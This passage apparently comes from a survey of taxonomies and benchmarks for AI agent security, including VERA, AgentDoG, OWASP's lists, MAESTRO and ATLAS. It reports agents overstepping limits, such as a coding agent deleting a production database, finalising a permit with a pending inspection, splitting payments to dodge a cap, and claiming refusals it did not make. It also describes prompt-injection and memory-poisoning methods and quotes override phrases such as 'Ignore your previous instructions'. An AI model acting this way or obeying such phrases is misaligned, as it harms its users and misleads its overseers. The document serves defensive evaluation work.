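When the set grew to 1,000 trajectories, five reviewers audited all of it. According to Li and colleagues, the reviewers changed 5 verdicts (one in 200) and 165 of the finer labels (about one in nine), spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. People evidently find it much easier to recognize an unsafe run than to categorize it. The same difficulty may explain some of the guard models' poor scores on failure modes, since a model gets no credit for a defensible label that differs from the reference label.

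The audit counts corrections, so it can't show how often two people working separately would choose the same label. Li and colleagues measured this agreement in a separate study on the original categories. The main results for OpenClaw and Codex include no agreement figures for the new categories, where the overlaps are worse.

Liu, Ren and colleagues did test their first model on tools it had never met in training, but not on unseen categories. The nearest thing to such a test comes from the next extension. *AgentDoG2* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that take many steps. It has 18 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, and its test set, ATBench-Pro, averages 49 tool calls per trajectory, compared with about three in ATBench. The team gave the new set to older guards as well as new ones:

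| Model | Test set | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | ATBench | 71.4 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
| | ATBench-Pro | 21.3 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| AgentDoG2 4B | ATBench-Pro | 39.7 | 38.3 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | ATBench | 38.0 | 14.1 | 37.6 |
| | ATBench-Pro | 45.7 | 40.8 | 47.0 |

(The AgentDoG 1.5 scores on ATBench differ slightly from the earlier ones because this is a later run.)

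The older guard lost 50 points on risk source, the axis that gained categories. GPT-6.1-Sol, which wasn't specially trained on either set of labels, improved on all three axes, so the new labels are not harder in themselves. The older guard's advantage seems to have depended heavily on the kind of data it was trained on. But the new trajectories are also about 15 times as long, and the published scores don't separate new categories from old, so length may explain much of the drop. A cleaner test would train a guard without one category, then add that category's definition to the instructions and check whether the guard could apply it.

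### Two designs that let categories overlap

*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) uses the sort of list that the Shanghai team rejects. Its 600 cases are split equally among six groups: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, injection through tool results, memory poisoning, memory extraction, and unsafe guesses about ambiguous requests. The first three are defined by where an instruction comes from, memory poisoning by how an attack persists, and memory extraction by what the attacker wants. An e-mail that makes the office assistant remember a false account number therefore fits two groups, one for its source and one for its persistence.

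Tian and colleagues acknowledge this openly, calling the groups "reporting families" rather than exclusive causal categories. They keep finer details, such as the channel and the target, as extra data on each case. This simple approach is enough for comparing models on the same 600 cases, but not for concluding that memory poisoning is more dangerous than indirect injection, since any difference in results between the two groups could come from cases that belong to both.

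They are stricter about what counts as failure, and they measure it in three ways. First, a language model judges whether the agent's answer goes along with the attack. Without added protection, this happened in 9.0% to 44.2% of cases, depending on the agent's model. Second, they check whether the answer or its record contains evidence of harm. Third, they run matching cases in a sandbox with simulated e-mail, files and databases, and a program checks what changed. Of 347 harms in the sandbox, 291 came from cases where the language model had judged that the agent's answer did not go along with the attack. Some mismatch is expected, because the two checks used separate runs and the agent had working tools only in the sandbox. AgentDoG's harm label comes from reading a trajectory that language models wrote, so it can't be checked against changes in a database.

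*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, from September 2026, uses the other design, which allows several labels per dimension. Its four dimensions are the parts of the system affected, the boundaries the attack crosses, the security properties it violates, and the types of agent architecture on which researchers have tried it. The doctored e-mail could count as affecting both the model's reasoning and its tools, and as violating both confidentiality and integrity, so an analyst can record both the payroll file and the transfer.

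However, the labels have no order, so they can show that an attack involved memory and a payment tool but not which came first. AgentDoG's axes at least run from cause to consequence. The architecture dimension also records only past experiments, so an attack that nobody has tried on a group of cooperating agents will lack that label, even if it would work on them.

Allowing several labels per case makes a taxonomy easier to extend. If the analyst adds a category for instructions in repository files, the README attack can gain that label and keep "indirect prompt injection". The old category then covers the same cases as before, and its figures remain comparable from year to year. However, the category counts no longer add up to the number of cases, and scoring a guard model gets more complicated because it can find one of two correct labels and miss the other.

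## VERA: a taxonomy compiled by AI and turned into tests

The AgentDoG team wrote new categories each time they took on a new kind of agent. VERA, which Feng, Lin and colleagues released in July 2026 and describe in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, instead uses a language model to read safety papers and sort what it finds into categories. Other language models then turn the categories into tests and run them against working agents.

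### From papers to categories

VERA's taxonomy has three trees. One covers harmful consequences, such as leaked credentials. Another covers attack methods, such as role play or prompt injection, and the third covers environments, such as e-mail or code hosting. Unlike AgentDoG's labels, the trees don't describe how the agent went wrong.

A model called the Summary Agent starts with a few broad search terms and retrieves papers. It adds a category only if at least five distinct papers or attack scenarios support it. If a paper describes a risk already in the taxonomy, the Summary Agent attaches the paper as further evidence. It also merges categories that describe the same thing in different words and deletes any that have lost their evidence. It bases its next searches on unfamiliar terms and thin branches of the taxonomy.

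After about 800 papers from arXiv and OpenReview, the trees had 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments at their finest level. Feng and colleagues say that merging and deleting let the trees settle into a stable structure. However, the search ends when its retrieval budget runs out, even if new papers are still adding categories. One of Nickerson's conditions for stopping was that new papers no longer add any. Feng and colleagues don't report how many categories the last papers added.

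An earlier project with the same lead author suggests that the size of such a taxonomy depends partly on how much the model reads. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, collected 110 papers in a similar way and ended up with 28 risk categories and 32 attack methods. (The comparison is loose, since the two projects may have drawn their categories more or less finely.)

### From categories to test cases

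A test case in VERA has three parts:

$$\sigma = \langle g, s_0, V_g \rangle.$$

Despite its name, the "safety goal" $g$ is the violation the attacker tries to bring about. The environment starts in state $s_0$, and the program $V_g$ returns 1 if the violation happened and 0 if it didn't.

Each goal combines one category from each tree, which allows

$$124 \times 77 \times 30 = 286{,}440$$

combinations. Many make no sense, such as a theft of source code in an environment with no code. For each of the 9,548 pairs of a risk and an attack method, VERA therefore samples ten environments and drops those that lack the necessary resources or actions. Removing near-duplicates leaves 39,078 goals, and further filtering leaves 1,600 finished cases.

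The 1,600 cases average about 13 per risk, and Feng and colleagues say they span all 124 risks. But they can include at most one in six of the possible pairs of a risk and an attack method, so the taxonomy names many more threats than the test suite covers.

Feng and colleagues don't trace any category back to particular papers, but they do give an example of a goal about leaked credentials. With some invented details, it would go through the pipeline like this:

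1. **Source.** Researchers publish studies of agents that leak passwords and keys. Feng and colleagues cite one about leaks through add-on skills. With enough such evidence, the Summary Agent adds data leakage to the tree of risks.
2. **Goal.** A language model combines "data leakage", "prompt injection" and "code hosting" into a concrete violation, the exposure of a repository's protected credentials.
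3. **Starting state.** A language model creates a repository in Gitea, a code-hosting program inside the sandbox, and puts a secret key in a private file. VERA saves the set-up commands and replays them exactly in every run.
4. **Check.** A language model writes a Python program that searches the repository's public comments for the key.
5. **Run.** Another model, the Control Agent, plays the user for up to ten turns. It begins with an ordinary request, perhaps for a summary of bug reports, and works towards the key. If the agent refuses, the Control Agent rewords the request.
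6. **Verdict.** If the Control Agent believes the attack worked, the Python program looks for the key. Finding it in a public comment means a verdict of 1, even if the agent claimed to have refused.

The check uses the final state of the environment when it can, and otherwise the record of tool calls. It uses the agent's answer only when the answer itself is the violation. This order makes sense because a tool call can fail and an agent can misreport what it did. But if the agent posted the key and later deleted the comment, a check of the final state could miss the leak.

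### More than nine attacks in ten succeeded

Every case comes in three versions. The harmless version contains only a legitimate task. In the "single-channel" version, the user is the attacker. In the "multi-channel" version, the attacker can also alter what tools return to the agent, for example by adding an instruction to a bug report.

Feng and colleagues tested four agent frameworks: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes. The figures are percentages of attempted runs:

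| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded, single-channel | 95.2 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| Attack succeeded, multi-channel | 93.1 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| Harmless task completed | 80.1 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.5 |

These rates are very high, but they apply to an attacker who talks to the agent directly and can keep trying for ten turns. Neither version of the attack covers the office assistant's usual problem, in which the clerk asking a question is honest but a stranger has sent a doctored e-mail. The results also don't show how safe Anthropic's models are, because Feng and colleagues list only models from other developers, such as OpenAI and Google. The figures for Claude Code may therefore describe Anthropic's software running another company's model.

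OpenClaw appears to be the safest of the four frameworks, but a crashed run counts as a failed attack, and Feng and colleagues say OpenClaw had more infrastructure failures than the others. The crashes also weaken their conclusion that the abilities that make an agent useful make it easier to attack. The frameworks rank in the same order on harmless tasks as on single-channel attacks, but crashes lower both success rates, so they could produce some of this pattern.

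Feng and colleagues also attribute the 20-point gap between the completion rate for harmless tasks (70.5%) and the success rate for single-channel attacks (90.6%) to the Control Agent's ability to adapt. This comparison can't support the claim, because completing a task and causing a violation are different outcomes with different checks. They note that a harmless task usually requires several correct steps, while an attack needs only one harmful change to succeed. To measure the effect of adapting, they would have to run the same attacks with a fixed script.

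### Nobody compared the verdicts with people's

Feng and colleagues report no comparison between VERA's verdicts and human ones. They stress that the checking programs are deterministic, but this only means that the same evidence always produces the same verdict. A language model wrote each program, and a badly written program will repeat the same wrong verdict whenever it is given the same evidence.

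Errors could make the rates too high or too low. A lenient program would count harmless behaviour as a violation. When the Control Agent reports that an attack failed, VERA records a 0 without running the program, so it misses any harm the Control Agent overlooked. Almost three in ten of the harmless runs failed, which gives some reason for concern. Feng and colleagues note that such a failure can indicate a faulty starting state or check, but they don't say how often it did. For comparison, *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a later benchmark paper, includes validation results for its specifications and its evaluator.

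The last stage of the pipeline is also untested. VERA saves verified runs and uses them to guide later searches and improve the cases, but Feng and colleagues don't compare versions with and without this feedback.

The closest evidence comes from the BraveGuard project, which trains guard models. A guard trained on cases from a fixed, hand-written taxonomy judged 58.3% of trajectories correctly on a separate benchmark. Accuracy rose to 74.8% with categories taken from papers, and to 83.7% when the guard's own mistakes guided the next round of cases. These results are encouraging for automatic taxonomies, but each step may also have added training data, which could explain part of the gain.

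### What published papers leave out

Feng and colleagues argue that agents change faster than any taxonomy that people maintain by hand, and that VERA can keep up by reading the literature. VERA can read faster than a committee, but it can only find risks that researchers have chosen to study. Researchers have reason to favor attacks that anyone can reproduce on a public agent, because these make good papers. They may never learn that a firm lost money through a badly configured payment tool, because the firm may not tell anyone.

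The requirement of five papers or scenarios keeps out one-off curiosities and duplicate names, but it also makes the taxonomy slow to include new threats. A threat that appears with a new tool will at first have only one or two reports, so the taxonomy will omit it when a firm has just connected the tool and most needs the warning.

Feng and colleagues write that the same method could "in principle" use vulnerability databases, vendors' security notices and structured threat reports, but all of the roughly 800 documents they used were papers. Such sources would probably reduce delays, since a vendor may publish a notice long before anyone writes a paper. They would need a different threshold, because a database entry usually describes one flaw in one product. They would also add their own bias towards flaws that somebody can report and patch.

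Feng and colleagues acknowledge in the BraveGuard paper that threats may be underrepresented if they are absent from public sources or hard to turn into tasks. They list security reports among the places to search, but when they report how much material they collected, they again mention only papers.

One gap in VERA comes from the way it builds cases, so more reading wouldn't fix it. Every goal must include an attack method, which rules out the office assistant's split invoice because it had no attacker. The closest thing is the harmless version of a case, but its check measures whether the agent completed the task, so an assistant that split the invoice might well pass.

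One experiment gives a rough idea of how well training on VERA's cases prepares a guard model for other test sets. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on data from VERA, and its accuracy on VERA's own cases rose from 67.0% to 93.0%. On R-Judge, an older set of 569 agent records, the trained guard scored 61.7%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained one. The size of this gain is uncertain because the BraveGuard paper reports 40.6% for what seems to be the same untrained model. Even 61.7% is modest, since a model that flagged nearly every R-Judge record as unsafe scored 53.7%. R-Judge also uses a different format and different labelling conventions, so threats missing from VERA are only one possible explanation for the modest score.

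### ForesightSafety-SAGE: people write the categories, a model writes the cases

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) use automation later in the process. They define five kinds of failure themselves and divide them into 16 subcategories, such as "objective drift" and "misleading context vulnerability". For each subcategory, experts describe how the failure happens, where the safety boundary lies, and what a safe agent would do. They also write seven complete scenarios.

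GPT-5.4 then generates 100 more candidates per subcategory. Another language model scores them, rules remove the faulty ones, and a selection step keeps 60 while limiting repetition of similar settings and tools. With the seven expert scenarios, this gives

$$16 \times (60 + 7) = 1{,}072.$$

In one scenario, an agent helps a city office process building permits. A summary lists all inspections as complete, but the source records show that a fire-safety inspection is pending. A simulated user keeps pressing the agent to move on, and in the recorded run the agent finalises the permit.

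Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with 12 models under two sets of instructions, one telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and another warning it about safety risks. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of runs that the judge, GPT-5.4, considered unsafe, which was 47.1% overall. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Unlike the VERA team, Jia and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-5.4, with people's. Individual annotators agreed with GPT-5.4 on 78.1% of their labels, almost as often as paired annotators agreed with each other (80.0% of runs). When both annotators gave the same label, GPT-5.4 matched it 85.2% of the time. Two people also rated 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their ratings were acceptable or better.

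The results also conflict with VERA's conclusion about useful agents. Among the 12 models, those with lower unsafe rates tended to make more progress on their tasks (Spearman's $\rho = -0.85$). One reason may be that many of these unsafe actions also do the task badly. For example, one agent deleted files when the user wanted a list of old files to consider deleting. In VERA, Feng and colleagues measured usefulness in separate runs without an attacker and compared frameworks, not models.

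### NVIDIA: people write the threats, and probes measure their progress

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from one agent, NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, tested this assistant.

They wrote 22 "threat snapshots". Each one specifies where the attack enters, what the attacker wants, where to measure the effect, and how to score it. The snapshot doesn't include the attack's wording, so testers can keep a threat fixed while they improve the attack. DoomArena's configuration, by contrast, combines the attacker's goal and the wording in one field. People wrote the initial attacks, and an automated attacker produced variants.

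Each snapshot had 21 attacks, which makes 462 pairs. The researchers ran each pair five times, because the agent doesn't always respond in the same way, and scored every run at three points in the agent's work:

$$22 \times 21 \times 5 = 2{,}310 \text{ runs}, \qquad 2{,}310 \times 3 = 6{,}930 \text{ measurements}.$$

The three points show whether an attack grows or fades as the agent works. Malicious text from documents or the web scored an average of 0.38 out of 1 after the agent's first summary but 0.17 in the final report. When the user was the attacker, the score barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44.

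For attacks through documents and the web, the test software inserts the malicious text directly into the search results. The scores therefore assume that the agent has already found the attacker's document, and estimating the chance of the whole attack requires multiplying by the chance that the agent finds it. This separation is useful for an attack tree like MATRA's, which requires a value for each step. A language model did most of the scoring. On a sample of 99 final reports, its score exactly matched the human score 76.8% of the time.

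### Why equal numbers don't measure risk

ForesightSafety-SAGE has 67 scenarios in every subcategory, and BraveGuard has between 243 and 276 tasks in each of its 28 categories. Equal numbers are a reasonable choice for a test because they keep popular topics from crowding out rare ones and make the estimates about equally precise. With 67 independent runs and a failure rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points in each category.

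But as with ATBench, the designers decide how many tests each category gets, so the number tells a firm nothing about how often its agent will meet a problem or how much damage a failure will do. A simple estimate of the expected loss is

$$L = \sum_c f_c \, r_c \, h_c,$$

where $f_c$ is how often the agent meets a situation in category $c$, $r_c$ is the share of those situations in which it fails, and $h_c$ is the average cost of a failure. A benchmark can estimate only $r_c$, and only if its scenarios resemble the real situations.

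Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office assistant fails 20% of tests with doctored invoices and 60% of tests with misleading meeting notes, and there are 67 tests of each. If the firm gets ten doctored invoices a year and each failure costs £5,000, its expected loss is £10,000 a year. If it gets fifty misleading notes a year and each failure costs £20, its expected loss is only £600, despite the higher failure rate. The benchmark's average failure rate of 40% doesn't help the firm decide which problem to prioritise, because it gives both categories the same weight.

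Even $r_c$ depends on how the test is set up. When Jia and colleagues raised the turn limit from four to ten, the unsafe rate for "long-horizon instability" rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, while the rate for "objective drift" stayed at 62.9%. VERA's figures for each risk are even harder to use, because they combine successful attacks with completed harmless tasks. The highest figure, 95.3% for "integrity", is therefore not a failure rate. *AgentS4D* (2026), another benchmark for agents, keeps task completion and safety separate.

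Unequal numbers don't measure risk either, unless the designers base them on real frequencies. In four of the eight NVIDIA snapshots where the user is the attacker, the user asks for information about making methamphetamine. The average score for such attacks would be different if the researchers had written one version of that request instead of four.

Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, but their "risk score" measures only how far an attack achieved its goal. If an attacker gets the agent to write "SYSTEM COMPROMISED" in a report, the score is 1. A phishing link in the same report would also score 1, although only the link could expose a reader's password.

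## OWASP and MAESTRO: threat lists that practitioners extend

VERA can only find threats that researchers have written about. People who build and defend agents for a living encounter other threats, and OWASP, a software-security foundation, invites them to write its threat lists.

OWASP has two main lists for agents. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, from February 2025, began with 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) calls it the "master" taxonomy. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025 and is meant for teams that want to know where to start. Its entries are numbered separately, from ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

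### Choosing ten risks

OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, technology providers and user organisations contributed to the Top 10. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that it received thousands of comments. Its expert review board included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

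According to Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, the team combined real incidents and exploits with experts' views and then consulted the public. Neither the launch article nor the press release explains how the team chose between candidates, for instance by vote or score. Many contributors sell security products, so they have a reason to favour threats that their products detect. One vendor's endorsement in the press release also promotes the vendor's own product. Public review should limit this bias but doesn't remove it.

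Each entry describes a risk, relates it to threats in other lists, gives examples and recommends defences. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, which could have happened to the office assistant, a poisoned memory entry influences an agent's check of a supplier payment. The agent assures a finance worker that the payment meets company policy, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

The table matches the Top 10 to the original 15 threats by name and description, so OWASP's own mapping may differ in places. The last column lists the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch.

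| Top 10 entry | Closest numbered threats | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | T2 Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3 Privilege compromise, T9 Identity spoofing | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T13 Rogue agents (in part) | GitHub MCP exploit |
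| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 Unexpected code attacks | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 Memory poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12 Agent communication poisoning | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 Cascading hallucinations | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | T15 Human trust manipulation | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T13 Rogue agents | Replit |

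Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident for four of the ten. This doesn't disqualify those four, but it means the evidence for the entries is uneven.

The office assistant's split invoice fits T7, which covers agents that depart from intended behaviour or policy. Its best match in the Top 10 is ASI10. That entry covers "rogue" agents, a strong term for an assistant that was trying to pay a bill on time, but it includes cases without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's account of the Replit incident, a coding agent invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database.

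OWASP's list of agent risks has exactly ten entries, so OWASP has to drop or merge one to add another, and a code such as ASI04 may then refer to a different risk. OWASP's older Top 10 for language-model applications avoids this ambiguity by putting the year in each code, as in "LLM01:25", but the agent codes in Sotiropoulos's slides have no year.

OWASP's numbered threat list has grown and now runs to T17. OWASP released version 1.1 alongside the Top 10 to align the two.

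OWASP has since updated the advice that accompanies its lists more than the lists themselves. On 10 November 2026 it published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide to designing, testing and running agents that covers access controls, runtime protection and the supply chain. In early December, OWASP still offered the Top 10 from a year earlier.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but objects that it doesn't cover attacks on machine-learning models or the ways in which agents affect one another. In MAESTRO, the analyst goes through a system layer by layer and looks for threats in each:

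| Layer | What it would include for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | The stored e-mails, files and supplier register |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that plans steps and calls tools |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers on which it runs |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alerts |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and the £5,000 cap |
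| 7. Agent ecosystem | The clerk, the payment service and any other agents |

Layer 6 applies to all the others. Going through the layers makes it harder to forget a whole part of the system, such as the logs. It also produces repetition. For example, Huang lists denial of service in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is harmless in a checklist, but it makes the total number of threats a poor measure of how much the list covers.

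In February 2026, an open-source playbook, also called MAESTRO, combined Huang's layers with OWASP's numbered threats. The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* reproduces T1 to T15 and adds T16 to T47, sorted by layer. The analyst works through ten phases, from the business context to a final report. A user can also open the playbook in Claude Code, which asks about the system and drafts the threat model.

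### How a new threat gets a number

Under the playbook, an organisation that finds a threat matching nothing in the catalogue first records it under a local identifier, such as "ORG-T1", and then proposes a shared number to OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. This lets the organisation use the new category without waiting for a committee, and it prevents two firms from giving different threats the same number, such as T48.

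If the firm wants to record "evasion of a spending limit by splitting payments", it must first decide whether T7 already covers this. One analyst would say it does, because splitting a payment is plainly a departure from policy. Another would say that T7 also covers deception, so the firm needs a narrower name to count split payments or test for them. The rule doesn't settle this, and the broader the existing descriptions are, the fewer threats will qualify as new.

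The playbook's additions don't follow its own rule very well. Its maintainers call T16 to T47 "formally cataloged entries" but warn that these numbers are local to the playbook and not part of OWASP's taxonomy. Under the rule, they should look more like ORG-T1. OWASP has also issued its own T16 and T17, so anyone who cites T16 now has to say whose it is. It is also unclear where the playbook's numbers came from. Elevate Consult's *Multi Agentic System Threat Modeling* attributes T1 to T25 to OWASP's multi-agent guide, which would mean that some of the numbers originated with OWASP.

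The catalogue also leaves a gap at T26 and T27, which the maintainers have reserved for threats that span several layers or that nobody has yet seen in a working system. The same document lists 12 "blindspot" threats that the numbered entries don't adequately cover, and 11 of them span more than one layer, too many for the two reserved numbers. The maintainers instead labelled the blindspots BV-1 to BV-12, which creates a third series alongside OWASP's numbers and the playbook's own.

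Some of the blindspots are useful additions. In BV-2, the operator of an MCP server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The operator of the office assistant's payment server could do this. Others overlap with older entries. BV-6, running up a victim's bill with expensive requests, is close to T4, resource overload. BV-8 covers data hidden in invisible characters, which Embrace The Red demonstrated against Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. This attack was already known by 2026, so "blindspot" here mostly means that the list had omitted it.

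It is too early to tell whether the second step of the rule works. MAESTRO's *Changelog* (2026) records only the first release, so it contains no example of a local threat that became a shared one. It also describes version 1.0 of OWASP's taxonomy as current, two months after OWASP released version 1.1.

### Seventeen proposals from outside

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 more threat classes in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, only four months after the guide came out. They consider ten missing from OWASP's framework and seven partly covered. They gave the classes names but no numbers.

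Unlike the Top 10, they start from what could go wrong in groups of agents, not just what has already happened. In one class of threat, attackers divide a forbidden task among several agents, each of which does something that looks acceptable. In another, which few people would find from incident reports, the defence causes the harm. For example, a filter rewrites a database request to make it safe but loses part of its meaning, so the database returns the wrong records or sensitive ones.

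But some of the gaps are smaller than the proposal suggests. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say that OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events, but the playbook describes T5 as false outputs that spread through a system. They also say that MAESTRO's layers don't address gaming of evaluation metrics. Huang had listed manipulation of these metrics under layer 5, though by an outside adversary rather than by the agents themselves, as in the new class.

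OWASP's numbered taxonomy has gained two entries since then, so at most two of the 17 proposals can have become separate entries. OWASP may have used others to improve existing entries, which would often be better.

### NIST's editions and MITRE's monthly releases

NIST revises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by publishing complete editions. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft, which NIST replaced more than three years later with the draft of a 2023 edition. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers prompt injection and the security of AI agents, according to the OECD. Hamin and colleagues (2026) released the draft of its successor on 9 November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

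The main advantage of an edition is that it doesn't change after publication. If a tester reports results for "indirect prompt injection" as the 2025 edition defines it, a reader can look up that definition years later. AgentDoG's version of that label, which became narrower in the Codex test set, lacks this protection. The disadvantage is that a firm that connects a new kind of tool just after an edition comes out may have to wait a year or two for official names for its threats.

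MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, changes much faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Anyone can propose a technique, and sixteen organisations, including banks, a hospital company and security vendors, have helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

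Cunningham and Dotter describe how techniques are proposed but not the standard a technique must meet. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *MITRE ATLAS* (2025), describes the catalogue as based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. If that is right, a technique can be included before any criminal has used it. MITRE also rates each technique's maturity, and users can filter by that rating to separate emerging threats from established ones. This is a good way to handle categories that have no real cases yet, because MITRE can include them without implying that they are common.

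MITRE does publish a rule about duplicates for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems. Contributors must search the existing entries, list the ones they checked and explain why their information is new. MITRE uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries, and it doesn't create a new technique for an example that an existing one covers. The MAESTRO playbook would benefit from a similar requirement, since its maintainers could then compare BV-6 with T4 before giving BV-6 a label.

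ATLAS is a catalogue of what adversaries do, so however often MITRE updates it, the split invoice won't have a natural place there.

### What a detector can see in one message

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for the company Ant Group using OWASP's lists. The risks it should catch are set out in a taxonomy called NSFA, short for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". The detector reads one message at a time, either a user's query or the model's response, and keeps no record of earlier ones, so the taxonomy excludes any risk that can only be recognised from several turns, a whole trajectory or the state of the system.

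For queries, this left 5 domains, which they divide into 24 risks and 160 variants:

| Domain | Typical query | Security property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreak | Ignore your previous instructions | Confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Malicious code and cyberattack | Write malware | Integrity |
| Sensitive information stealing | Reveal your system prompt | Confidentiality |
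| Dangerous operations and tool abuse | Use a tool to destroy data | Integrity |
| Resource abuse | Start a task that never ends | Availability |

The first domain contains techniques and the other four contain aims, so a query can fall under both a technique and an aim. The tree for responses is smaller, with 2 domains, 4 risks and 25 variants.

By the researchers' count, NSFA covers 8 of the 10 items in OWASP's list for language-model applications, 8 of the 17 numbered agent threats, and 6 of the 10 in the agent Top 10. They sort the uncovered items into three groups: problems involving several agents, such as cascading failures; architecture and governance issues, such as sandboxing, audit logs and the supply chain; and limits of the model, such as misinformation due to hallucination. A firm using this detector would need other ways to test for these.

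Even these counts overstate how many threats are covered. Li, Yi and colleagues count memory poisoning as covered, but an instruction such as "remember that this supplier has changed banks" has the same wording whether the claim is true or false. They also count training-data poisoning, which an attacker can do without sending the agent a query.

The detector would probably miss both of the office assistant's standard problems. When a doctored e-mail causes a transfer, the clerk's query is innocent. The researchers rely on the response check to catch attacks that arrive through tool results, but it looks for harmful technical content and leaked credentials, not ordinary-looking payments. The split invoice is paid in two payments of £4,000, and if the detector sees them in separate messages, each appears to be within the cap.

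The researchers also tested the detector on material from five public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. They took the attacker's text out of its e-mail or tool result and presented it as a separate query. This helped the detector in the same way that Zhang and Jiang's control experiment helped the general model, by letting it read the attacker's goal in words. The largest version caught 97.6% of the risky queries, but its precision implies that it also flagged about a third of the harmless ones (about 375 of 1,120), compared with about 4% on the researchers' own query benchmark. The harmless queries from the public benchmarks may have been harder to distinguish from attacks. Li, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmarks may overstate the detector's performance, because the same team built the taxonomy, the training data and the tests.

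To add a category to the detector, the researchers leave the main model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a head, on top of it. With a new head for hateful, violent and sexual content, the detector scored within one point of the best model they compared it with. They also report that going from 5 heads to 50,000 adds only about 9 milliseconds per message. But the 50,000 were copies of the same five, so the test doesn't show whether that many different heads would be accurate. Adding heads also wouldn't give the detector a record of the first £4,000 payment when it checks the second.

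### Many hands, many numbers

Li, Yi and colleagues could publish those coverage figures because OWASP's threats have public names and numbers. Without them, each team would compare its taxonomy with a different private list, and nobody could combine the results. Having a shared reference is probably the greatest benefit of open lists. Outsiders can also find gaps in them quickly, as Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt did, whereas NIST's contributors have to wait for the next draft.

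The same openness makes the level of detail uneven. T14 covers people who exploit agents through crafted requests, which could describe almost any malicious user, while BV-9 covers only the case where permissions change between the moment an agent checks them and the moment it acts. If a firm tests one case for each entry, it will spend as much effort on BV-9 as on everything in T14. The percentage of entries covered has the same weakness, which is one reason NSFA's coverage ranges from 47% to 80% depending on the list.

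Lists also diverge, even within one organisation. OWASP has a third list of ten agent risks in its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Tool misuse is first on that list and manipulation of an agent's goals is tenth, whereas in the Top 10 they are second and first. The third list includes untraceable agents, which the Top 10 lacks, but omits the Top 10's entry for people who trust an agent too much. A company that revises its own list, as Microsoft and Cisco have, can merge two entries without negotiating with anyone, but OWASP would have to bring together separate groups of volunteers.

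Another problem is that anyone may copy and change an open list. The playbook's maintainers warn that unofficial versions may contain altered threat numbers or weakened defences. Such changes matter more than they would in a printed list because Claude Code follows the playbook's instructions when it drafts a threat model.

The usual remedy for drift is a table that maps one list to another. The MAESTRO playbook includes mappings to STRIDE, ATLAS and both of OWASP's Top 10s. But OWASP's three agent lists, the playbook, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy make six lists, and mapping every pair would take 15 tables. Whenever one list changed, somebody would have to check the five tables that include it, and ATLAS could change every month.

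## Microsoft's list of agent failures after a year of red teaming

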